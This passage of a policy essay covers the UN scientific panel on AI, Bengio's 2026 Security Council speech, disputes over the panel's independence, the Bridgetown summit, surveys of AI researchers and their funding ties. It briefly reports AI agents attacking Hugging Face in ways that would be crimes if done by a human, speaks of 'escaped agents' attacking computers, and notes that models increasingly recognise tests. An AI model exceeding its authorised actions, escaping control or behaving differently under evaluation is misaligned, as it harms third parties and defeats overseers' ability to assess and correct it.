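The panel did not discuss military uses of AI, including autonomous weapons, because the Assembly's resolution forbids it. It concluded that the military aspects of chemical and biological risks also lie outside its mandate. The panel can therefore assess whether a chatbot might help a terrorist make a pathogen, but not whether it might help an army do so. The exclusion probably made the panel acceptable to the military powers. It also means diplomats negotiating over autonomous weapons get no help from the UN's main scientific body on AI.

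The resolution also requires the panel to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The members mostly kept to that, but some sentences come close to advice. The panel wrote that a "balanced approach" would combine binding laws with voluntary measures. It also called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuous talks between governments, scientists and AI companies. A UN body has an interest in that conclusion, and the panel would have been less open to criticism if it had compared the UN with other possible hosts in more detail.

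### The Geneva dialogue

On 6 and 7 July 2026 the panel presented its findings at the Global Dialogue in Geneva, which El Salvador and Estonia chaired. The United Nations (2026) expected more than 30 panel members to attend. Officials from countries with no AI laboratories could question panel members directly, which few had been able to do at the AI summits.

Guterres introduced the report at its launch with the words "do not wait". Journalists there asked the co-chairs which commitments they would seek in Geneva. Ressa replied that the panel does not prescribe policy and that the prescribing would happen at the dialogue, where states take part (United Nations transcript). But the dialogue is a forum for discussing the problem the panel describes, and the resolution does not give either body the task of writing rules.

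Companies gained a forum of their own that week. The AI for Good Global Commission, led jointly by Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, and President Paul Kagame of Rwanda, was due to meet for the first time in Geneva on 8 July. Its members include Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, according to Common Dreams. Brookings sees the commission as part of a broader trend in which company leaders have a regular place in discussions with heads of state. The scientific panel was supposed to give governments a source of knowledge independent of those companies, but some of the same governments were due to hear from both that week.

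### Bengio at the Security Council

Bengio addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. He had also addressed it a year earlier, before the panel had any members (CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*). Between the two speeches, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he told the Council that AI agents had taken actions "that would be crimes if committed by a human", and that companies could slow down but should not be relied on to do so.

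He then asked for much more than the panel could have requested. He said developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe before they train it and again before they release it. They should also monitor and report all security incidents, using a common definition and a shared reporting system. He wanted governments to license frontier AI, as they license medicines, aviation and nuclear energy, and to require its developers to carry liability insurance.

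Under most existing laws, a company can release a model unless a regulator finds a reason to stop it. Licensing would reverse this burden of proof by requiring the company to convince the regulator before it could proceed. This would be a strong safeguard if experts knew how to prove that a model is safe, but the panel had just reported that evaluation methods are underdeveloped and that models increasingly recognise tests. A strict regulator might therefore have to refuse every licence, while a lenient one would approve models on weak evidence.

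If insurance were compulsory, developers could not operate without it, and insurers would charge careless developers more or refuse to cover them. Because insurers would have to pay for accidents, they would have a financial reason to inspect safety work. But no insurer could pay for a catastrophe. With nuclear power, governments usually limit the operator's liability and may accept part of the remaining cost. Insurance would probably do more to prevent moderately large accidents, such as an attack by escaped agents on other companies' computers, than to prevent the disasters that worry Bengio most.

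The heads of two leading AI companies also spoke. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards and a rapid system for reporting incidents. He said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can keep it safe. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed ways for states to evaluate and verify frontier systems.

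All three speakers wanted more international cooperation, and both Bengio and Altman wanted incident reporting. The main difference was over who decides whether a company may proceed. As reported, Altman's proposal requires a company to have good evidence before it proceeds, while Bengio wants outsiders to judge that evidence and a government to be able to refuse permission.

The Security Council can adopt binding decisions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. At this meeting the United States rejected international controls on AI and China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Bengio's proposals had no realistic chance there in the short term, but national governments could introduce licences or compulsory insurance on their own.

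### One person in two roles

At the launch in July, an Al Jazeera reporter had asked why the panel did not recommend an international body to analyse new models before release. Bengio answered that making recommendations was not the panel's role. He later added that recommendations would make its work "very politicized" and damage its ability to provide evidence. Twelve weeks later, he asked the Security Council for something very similar to what the reporter had suggested.

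There are good arguments for letting Bengio do both. Panel members serve in a personal capacity, and the resolution restricts what the panel may publish, not what its members may say elsewhere. His views were well known when the other members elected him, which made them easier to allow for than if he had hidden them. He also could not have written them into the report alone, because it needed broad agreement among 40 people. If scientists had to give up public argument to join an assessment, many of those who know most about the risks might refuse to serve. New evidence had also appeared in the meantime, since the attack on Hugging Face took place the same month the report was published.

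The best counterargument draws on Bengio's own view that recommendations from the panel would politicise its evidence. Recommendations from its co-chair may do so too, even if he speaks only for himself. He did not mention the panel in his speech, but Xinhua introduced him as its co-chair. Ressa had been more careful in July. When a journalist asked what would happen if governments failed to act, she said that she was "speaking not as a panel chair" before suggesting that citizens should put pressure on them. In 2010 a review by the world's science academies raised the same concern about the UN's climate panel, warning that its leaders would harm its credibility if they strayed into advocacy.

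The speech is also more urgent in tone than the report. In the report, the gap between capabilities and safeguards "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", while in the speech the dangers are "real and imminent". The summer's incidents can partly explain this change, but a government that dislikes the report could use the speech to argue that the report's co-chair had made up his mind.

Bengio also has a professional interest in the answer. He is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build AI that is safe by design, and he asked the Security Council for international agreements to support that kind of solution. He said openly that he was working towards it, and scientists naturally research the approach that seems most promising. Still, a drug-safety committee member who was developing a treatment would normally leave the room when the committee discussed it.

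The two roles seem compatible for most of the panel's work. They conflict most clearly over one of its planned briefs, which will assess governance instruments and how well they work. If that brief covers licensing and insurance, Bengio will help lead an assessment of measures he has already urged on the Security Council. He could avoid most of the conflict by leaving that brief to others and stating, as Ressa did, when he is not speaking as co-chair.

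### The dispute over independence

Dignum had belonged to the body that recommended the panel, but she became one of the panel's earliest critics. On 8 July Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, argued that the panel had asked the public to trust it without giving enough reasons to. Dignum's earlier role, which they disclosed, makes it hard to dismiss the article as hostility to the idea of a panel.

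Tucker and colleagues first complained about the panel's funding. The panel names four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology sector. It does not state how much each gave, whether the support was cash or services, or what conditions applied. It also had not published its members' declarations of interests. Tucker and colleagues stressed that none of this is evidence of undue influence. The website that published their article has also received money from the Omidyar Network, as its editors noted.

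The panel's dependence on donors is unlikely to end soon. When Bengio briefed the General Assembly in June, he praised the meeting in Madrid and asked governments to help pay for more meetings. Tucker and colleagues would prefer that contributions go into a common pool, so that no government's money could be linked to a particular piece of work.

Tucker and colleagues' second complaint was about procedure. They wanted the panel to set out competing views side by side, with the evidence for each. The panel's mandate includes documenting scientific disagreements as well as agreement. The panel states that its report represents "a broad consensus among its members" and that no member has to endorse every point, but it does not explain what counts as broad or how it treats minority views. It has also published no equivalent of the dissenting footnotes that the *International AI Safety Report*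 allows.

They also questioned the panel's choice of subjects. They thought it emphasised frontier AI and catastrophic risk over the harms of existing systems, and that this emphasis matched the research interests of some of its most prominent members. They wanted to know how the panel had ranked its priorities, but did not doubt anyone's integrity. The EU expert group had split more sharply over the same issue, and Dignum had sided with those concerned about present harms there too. The criticism is only partly fair, because the panel devoted two of its seven chapters on particular fields to human rights, culture and child safety. But Bengio told the Assembly only that the members had chosen the themes for their relevance to policy, and did not explain how they had weighed one against another.

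Another objection was that the panel relied on evidence from the companies it was assessing. The panel warned that developers conduct many of the safety assessments themselves, then used developers' results for some of its own claims. flyingpenguin's blog post *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI* points out that the panel's box on the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model relies on two Anthropic pages and a post by Mozilla, which took part in Anthropic's programme for testing the model. Such evidence may well be accurate, and often nobody else has any. A short note on where it came from, like the asterisks in the *International AI Safety Report*, would have let readers judge it for themselves.

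Eryk Salvaggio criticised the panel's definition of AI for leaving people out, but considers it sensible that a passage on human rights in the same report describes "design and deployment decisions" as the main causes of harm. The working groups may have written in different ways and had too little time to make the text consistent.

The UN and the panel have answered some of these criticisms. The UN says that members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, and that it does not review or approve the panel's findings. Members have also promised not to take instructions from governments or anyone else. The people who help with drafting answer to the panel on content and to the United Nations University only on administrative matters. Ressa told the Assembly that members had "held the line" despite feeling the influence of governments and of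 an industry that funds much of the field.

These answers deal fairly well with the worry that governments might rewrite the findings, as they can with the climate panel's summary. They are weaker on conflicts of interest. Only UN officials can read the members' declarations of interest, so the declarations don't help outsiders decide whether to trust a member. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and the European Commission publishes those of its own scientific panel on AI. The climate panel keeps its forms confidential but has a standing committee to review them. Tucker and colleagues recommend publishing the declarations and having a committee review them, with rules on when a member must withdraw from a discussion.

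They also want a clearer separation between the panel and its secretariat. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat, with staff from other UN agencies. The office has its own policy goals, and the Council on Foreign Relations reports that governments had been unwilling to give it this job. Its head, Amandeep Singh Gill, was also a member of the advisory body. His experience is useful to a panel that had to begin work within weeks, but an official who helped propose the panel now runs its support staff.

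### The Barbados meeting

At the General Assembly in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The preliminary report may have contributed to the increase, but the summer's incidents probably contributed more.

On 23 November Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. More than 250 participants attended from governments, technology companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society (谭, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, 2026). Guterres called AI "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind" (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). He asked governments to take no more than a year to develop an international framework for managing its risks, with independent and credible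 oversight.

Guterres suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a system for evaluating AI and minimum requirements for oversight, according to The Munich Eye's *Antonio Guterres urges AI risk framework within a year at Barbados summit*. He also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses so they could learn from one another (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). Two months earlier, Bengio had asked the Security Council for independent evaluation and shared incident reporting. Altman had also asked for incident reporting, and participants in the scientists' dialogues had proposed it in 2024, so the resemblance does not show whose advice Guterres took. In his published remarks, Guterres did not adopt Bengio's more distinctive requests for licences and compulsory insurance.

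Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, argued that a country that cannot understand or regulate AI systems cannot protect its people, so every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants supported an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. They also proposed regional pools of specialised AI chips, which governments, companies and charities would fund together. The summit's final text, the Bridgetown Call to Action, included a request for more investment in poorer countries' AI capacity.

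Shared chips would help researchers in small countries but would not make those countries independent. The Tech Policy Press article *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* makes this point about a proposed UN-supported fund for AI. A country can own a data centre and still rely on Nvidia's chips, Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud services and OpenAI's models. The scientific panel had warned that countries in this position may gain access to AI "while losing practical control" over its standards and safeguards.

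Guterres's deadline is ambitious. States were about to miss his earlier deadline of 2026 for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The United States opposes international controls, and in September President Trump got several technology executives to sign an agreement based mainly on self-regulation (The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026)). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to press for the framework. The panel's first full annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue, scheduled for May 2027 in New York (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page), halfway through the year that Guterres allowed.

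## Whom these researchers speak for and who funds them

Other AI researchers did not choose Bengio, Russell or Dignum to represent them. Members of the UN scientific panel elected Bengio as co-chair, but the Secretary-General had selected those members. In most other cases, officials invited the researchers. Before the UN panel existed, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University wrote in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that he had found no established process by which AI researchers could agree on policy. Surveys of AI researchers are the nearest substitute for such a process.

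### Four surveys of AI researchers

For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) asked researchers whom they trusted to manage AI and what work they objected to. The research group AI Impacts mostly asked for forecasts. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a University College London survey, probably the largest so far. Rossi's scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, surveyed its own community for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025).

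| Survey | Date of answers | Number of answers | People invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | September and October 2019 | 524 (17 per cent) | Authors at two leading machine-learning conferences |
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | 2,778 (15 per cent) | Authors from major conferences and journals |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June and July 2024 | 4,260 (response rate 7.6 per cent) | Authors of AI preprints since 2020 |
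| AAAI | Between summer 2024 and spring 2025 | 475 (no rate given) | The society's community, including students |

Most people ignored the invitations, and those with strong feelings about AI's effects were probably more likely to answer. The answers also predate the much stronger models of the past year, so researchers might respond differently now.

### Extinction as a probability and as a worry

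AI Impacts asked researchers to estimate the probability of advanced AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent. Depending on the question's wording, 38 to 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more.

O'Donovan and colleagues asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted 3,718 written replies into categories. Only 3.4 per cent mentioned existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and jobs (7.1).

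These results are compatible. A researcher who sees a 5 per cent chance of extinction may still name online fraud as the main worry, because fraud is already happening. People asked for a probability will give a number even if they have never thought about the subject, and O'Donovan and colleagues object to treating researchers as forecasters. Their own question let respondents name only one worry, so it cannot show how seriously people take the others. They also counted "alignment and control", "advanced AI" and "disempowerment" separately from existential risk. Adding all three could triple the figure in the paper's summary to about 10 per cent, which is still a small minority. The true total may be lower, because one reply could belong to several categories.

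The same team used public research money to publish its first results in *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025). Its first conclusion was that researchers hold a range of views. The team wrote that these views were "currently drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people" (quoted in Tech Brew, 2025).

However, the survey gives little support to the view that governments should listen to Dignum instead of Bengio. Only 4.5 per cent of replies mentioned bias, barely more than mentioned existential risk. Women were twice as likely as men to mention bias (8 per cent compared with 4), and 81 per cent of respondents were men. A survey of a profession with more women might therefore have ranked Dignum's concerns somewhat higher.

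Fifty-one per cent of respondents thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable, and 24 per cent disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable worried more about existential risk, but they were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Bengio and Russell seem unusual in expecting very capable systems and wanting to slow development.

Some of the disagreement may come from what people have read. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey of 111 experts, reports that those least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Perhaps they would worry more if they knew the arguments. But people who already worry are also more likely to study them, and a single survey cannot separate the two explanations.

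Researchers' opinions are weak evidence about events that have never happened, so Bengio may be right even if most of his colleagues worry about something else. But a minister who hears him should not assume he is reporting the profession's main concern.

### Weapons, trust and regulation

Walsh and Russell are much closer to their colleagues on weapons. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, 58 per cent of respondents strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons. Only 6 per cent felt as strongly about military logistics software, so most did not object to all military work. O'Donovan and colleagues also found much weaker support for government spending on military AI than on healthcare or education.

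Zhang and colleagues also asked how far people trusted various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 to 3. Researchers gave the EU 1.98 and the UN 1.74, while the American public had given the UN 1.06 in a separate survey. The public trusted the American military more than researchers did, giving it 1.56, compared with 0.73 from researchers working in the United States. Scientists who take their concerns to the UN therefore probably have more support from their colleagues than from American voters. This may help explain why American governments have been able to reject their proposals with little political damage.

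Most researchers seem to favour some regulation. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts and found that, like the public, they wanted more regulation, although they were more optimistic about AI than the public was. In the University College London survey, two thirds agreed that people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects. A majority also thought the technology industry had too much power to set research priorities, a concern similar to Bengio's about concentrated power.

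Four of the six researchers worked on the AAAI survey's report. Rossi chose its panel of 24, including Dignum and Russell, and Bengio contributed to the chapter on AGI. Rossi, the society's outgoing president, presented the results at its 2025 conference, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). Russell wrote the chapter on ethics and safety with Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University. They call it misleading to assign present harms to "ethics" and future ones to "safety", since AI can already be unsafe and it would be unethical to build something likely to wipe out humanity.

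Respondents could choose their topics, and the percentages in that chapter suggest that only about 160 of the 475 answered the questions on ethics and safety. Of those, 75 per cent considered misinformation one of the most pressing problems. Regulation was chosen as a way to make AI safer by 61 per cent, fewer than chose education (74 per cent) or technical research (72 per cent), and 56 per cent wanted more coordination between people concerned with present problems and those concerned with long-term ones.

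A halt was much less popular. In the survey's section on AGI, 77 per cent of respondents put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. But about 70 per cent opposed a halt to AGI research that would last until people could fully control the results. Bengio and Russell signed a call for something similar in October 2025, and on this evidence they spoke for a minority. Walsh, who had opposed the 2023 pause, was closer to the majority.

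Researchers also differ on open models. Most respondents to the University College London survey wanted advanced models to be open source, a term the survey did not define. Participants in the 2026 London meeting of Chinese and Western scientists, including Bengio and Russell, thought it was particularly important to delay the release of dangerous open-weight models.

### Citations and media attention

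Policy citations are another way to check whether a few people dominate. Asatani and colleagues found them much less concentrated in AI than in climate modelling. The intergovernmental bodies that cite AI research also have no single organisation at their centre, as they did with the World Health Organization for Covid-19.

This hardly fits the idea that a handful of scientists dominate AI policy. But citations leave out informal exchanges and the politics of choosing advisers, as Asatani and colleagues acknowledge. Even many citations do not prove influence, because an official can cite a paper to support a decision the government has already made.

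Asatani and colleagues did not measure media attention, though they cite earlier research in which press coverage made citations in policy documents even more unequal. Newspaper coverage of the 2023 open letters focused mainly on their famous signatories, so press attention may well be more concentrated than policy citations. Nobody seems to have compared the two for AI.

Committee seats and citations can reinforce each other, as in climate science. Of the 258 most influential climate modellers, 97 had helped write reports for the UN climate panel. Governments may have invited these modellers because their work was already important, or cited the work because they knew the modellers. AI now has similar bodies, so citations in AI may become more concentrated too.

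### Whether AI researchers can still bargain

AI researchers can also put pressure on the companies that employ them. Belfield argued in 2020 that their activism had succeeded because they shared a coherent culture and because demand for their skills exceeded supply. A company could not quickly replace a group of specialists who left, and its rivals would gladly hire them. The specialists could therefore threaten to leave at little risk, as Google's staff did over Project Maven. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, 31 per cent said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, and 25 per cent said they would speak out in public.

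The argument that scarce employees could restrain AI companies already looked weaker before AI could do much of their work. In 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. In the most successful staff revolt of the period, in November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, whom it had just dismissed. He returned within days. Scarcity gave these employees great power, but they used it to overrule a non-profit board that existed partly to restrain the company.

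AI systems now do much of the coding at leading laboratories. This weakens the position of ordinary engineers most, because if some of them leave, the rest can continue with more help from AI. A few senior researchers who decide what to try next are probably still very hard to replace, and companies have offered some of them enormous pay packages. But ten well-paid people who refuse to take part must make a much greater personal sacrifice than 3,000 colleagues who sign a letter, and they seem less representative of their profession.

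Employees still have information that outsiders lack. In June 2024 a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked companies to let staff report dangers without retaliation, and Bengio and Russell endorsed the request. Whistleblowing depends more on legal protection than on demand for employees' labour, so they could still use it to put pressure on companies if automation made them easier to replace.

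The six relied little on threats to withhold their labour, apart from the boycott of KAIST, which Walsh organised and Bengio joined. They are useful to governments because they understand advanced AI and, in most cases, do not work for the companies that build it. Such people may become scarcer. AAAI notes that more and more AI researchers work for companies, where the necessary hardware is easier to get.

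### Employers, donors and investments

All six have some financial tie to people or organisations with an interest in AI policy.

| Person | Main position | Other ties |
|---|---|---|
| Tallinn | Investor and donor | Early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic; co-founder of the Future of Life Institute |
| Bengio | Université de Montréal; LawZero | Donors to LawZero, including Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute |
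| Russell | University of California, Berkeley | Grants to his research centre from Open Philanthropy |
| Rossi | IBM | An early research grant from the Future of Life Institute |
| Dignum | Umeå University | A research programme financed by Sweden's Wallenberg foundations |
| Walsh | University of New South Wales | A fellowship from the Australian Research Council, a public body |

In 2020 Tallinn promised to give away, every year for five years, at least the value of 20,000 units of the cryptocurrency ether at the year's lowest price. For 2024 this came to $42 million. He reported in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* that he had given $51 million in grants and spent another $2 million on administration and software. He also pledged at least $10 million to the 2025 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which helps distribute his money, and called its funds "ridiculously contested".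 Many organisations that warn about AI therefore compete for a single donor's money.

He has also invested in AI companies. He was an early investor in DeepMind, and in May 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million. Anthropic's value has multiplied many times since, so any shares he kept could pay for far more grants than he has made. He reasoned that his money would replace money from less careful investors and give him a voice inside the companies. In 2023 he told Semafor that he thought this approach had failed.

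Soon after Anthropic released its first Claude model, Tallinn signed the letter asking for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. A pause could have hurt his investment in Anthropic, but it could also have helped the company catch up with OpenAI, which was then ahead, so his signature doesn't show what motivated him. His long record of donations is better evidence that he believes what he says about the danger. Even so, if a government asks him how strictly to regulate advanced AI, he has a large financial stake in the answer.

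The Future of Life Institute is funded very differently from most campaign groups. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, donated tokens that the institute valued at about $665 million, though their price was unstable and so many were hard to sell at once. A gift of that size frees the institute from constant fundraising, so it has little need to please new donors, but it also has no large membership to answer to.

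Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, started in June 2025 with nearly $30 million. Its backers included Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute, Schmidt Sciences and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, finances Schmidt Sciences with his wife, and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife provide most of Open Philanthropy's money. Schmidt, Moskovitz and Tallinn all invested in Anthropic's 2021 funding round. LawZero said that being a non-profit would protect its research from commercial and government pressure. The structure prevents investors from demanding a profit, but it leaves the organisation dependent on a few wealthy people, several of whom have invested in an AI company.

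The institute that organised several of the open letters Bengio signed also helps pay for his research at LawZero. He had publicly warned of losing control of AI for two years before LawZero existed, so the institute's funding of it cannot have created his opinion. The funding still matters when he helps assess which remedies work. LawZero discloses it in its announcements.

### IBM and academic capture

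Rossi's main tie is to her employer, IBM. *The Presidential Panel 2025 on the Future of AI Research* lists her as "IBM Fellow and AI Ethics Global Leader". IBM sells AI systems, and its preference for regulating uses of AI matches the letter Rossi signed in 2023. She studied how machines could respect constraints and preferences long before she joined IBM, so the company may have hired someone who already shared its approach. AAAI states that her panel's findings are the members' own opinions and do not represent their employers. This is probably true, but any company's head of AI ethics would find it difficult to campaign for a law that the company strongly opposed.

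Professors can also depend on companies. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts from universities, government and civil society about industry's influence on American AI policy. They counted this influence as capture only if the resulting policy was against the public interest. In ten interviews, experts raised academic capture, in which companies influence academics who then influence officials. Only agenda-setting (15 interviews) and direct advocacy (13) came up more often.

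The experts described several ways in which it works:

- Companies pay for laboratories and research centres, which can change what people there choose to study.
- Universities lack the computing power to study large models, so academics need a company's help and may prefer questions that interest the company.
- Students expect to work in industry, which gives them a reason to adopt its view of the technology.
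- Companies give advisory seats, professorships or time off from teaching to academics who already agree with them.

A company can, without any dishonesty, support people who already hold convenient convictions "rather than paying them to change their view", as one interviewee put it. Each academic remains independent, but those whose views suit the company have more time, staff and publicity than the others. Some critics of corporate power have company ties too. One expert recalled asking a group of them at a conference on fairness in AI how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large share had.

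Wei and colleagues studied only the United States and did not choose their interviewees at random. They did not claim that companies had already captured US AI policy. Their interviews show that informed people consider academic capture a serious problem, but they do not show how often it changes a law. Some industry involvement is useful, because officials need to know how the systems work. Wei and colleagues propose reducing dependence on companies through independent research money, public computing facilities and better careers outside industry.

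Bommasani wants NeurIPS, the field's largest conference, to organise a scientific consensus on AI policy, although he concedes that it too depends heavily on the AI industry for money and that industry is well represented among its leaders. He thinks it could manage this with conflict-of-interest rules like those it uses for reviewing papers. Those rules work fairly well when one reviewer has a tie to one author, but they would be harder to apply when most of the leading experts have ties to a few companies that all want the same policy.

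### Whether donors choose the risks

Critics say wealthy donors have the opposite effect, making governments hear too much about extinction. They mostly mean donors in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good with their money and careers. Many members prioritize catastrophic risks. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* applies this criticism to AI Impacts, which has received money from Effective Altruism Funds. Some researchers suspect the movement influenced how the AI Impacts survey asked about extinction. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher quoted in the article, says some people in AI think the focus on existential risk comes at the expense of other issues.

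In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding a programme that placed AI specialists in the offices of American legislators and in government departments. The fellows could explain a subject that few staff members understood, but critics feared they would also bring their funder's priorities. The programme's organisers replied that they did not tell fellows what to recommend.

The charge is plausible if it concerns the whole debate rather than individual scientists. Donors, like companies, can look for people who already agree with them and help those people be heard. Donors paid for secretariats, conferences and full-time staff, and someone with that support can answer a government consultation within two weeks, which a professor with the same expertise and a full teaching load often can't do.

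The evidence that money changed anyone's mind is much weaker. The Future of Life Institute used Musk's 2015 gift to fund research grants, including one each to Russell and Rossi. Russell signed the pause letter eight years later, while Rossi signed the milder AAAI letter. Bengio, who was already famous and had a secure university post, has said that the speed of progress changed his mind. Donors probably had more effect on how many people worked on catastrophic risk than on what its best-known advocates believed.

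Researchers who focus on present harms also have donors. Timnit Gebru founded her research institute in 2021 with $3.7 million from the Ford and MacArthur foundations and others. The UN scientific panel accepts money from governments and a private fund, and industry held half the seats on the EU expert group. Wei and colleagues, whose study was funded by gifts to the RAND Corporation, examined only corporate influence, so they could not compare the power of companies with that of donors. Companies appear to have far more people working in Washington, since by the figures Wei and colleagues cite, industry organisations hired 85 per cent of the lobbyists who dealt with AI in 2023.

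### Researchers from poorer countries

All six researchers live and work in rich countries, and surveys of their colleagues have much the same bias. In the University College London survey, 17 per cent of respondents worked in low- and middle-income countries, and 60 per cent of those were in China or India, leaving fewer than 300 people across 45 other countries. The survey was in English and reached only people who had published in English. In the AAAI survey, 92 per cent of respondents came from North America, Asia or Europe. Nobody on Rossi's panel worked at an institution in Africa, Latin America, China or India, although one of the additional contributors was from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras.

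Citations follow a similar pattern, with some exceptions. Asatani and colleagues found that intergovernmental bodies cited an unusually high share of papers from western and northern Europe and from South Africa, and a low share from eastern Europe and much of East Asia. Most of the differences between countries became small once the team accounted for where scientists published, what they cited and whether policy documents had already cited their work. A newcomer from Nairobi or Lima therefore has a double disadvantage, because officials tend to cite people they have cited before and few of those people are the newcomer's colleagues.

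Asatani and colleagues suggest rotating committee members and helping early-career scientists from under-represented regions to take part. The UN scientific panel already limits how many members each country can have. But members need time for unpaid work, and a scientist at a poorly funded university may have no assistant, no computing budget and no institute to pay for travel. Many of the organisations that could pay for this are the donors and companies whose influence worries the critics. Public money would avoid that problem, but the governments of poorer countries have little to spare, and many want to spend it first on computers and training.
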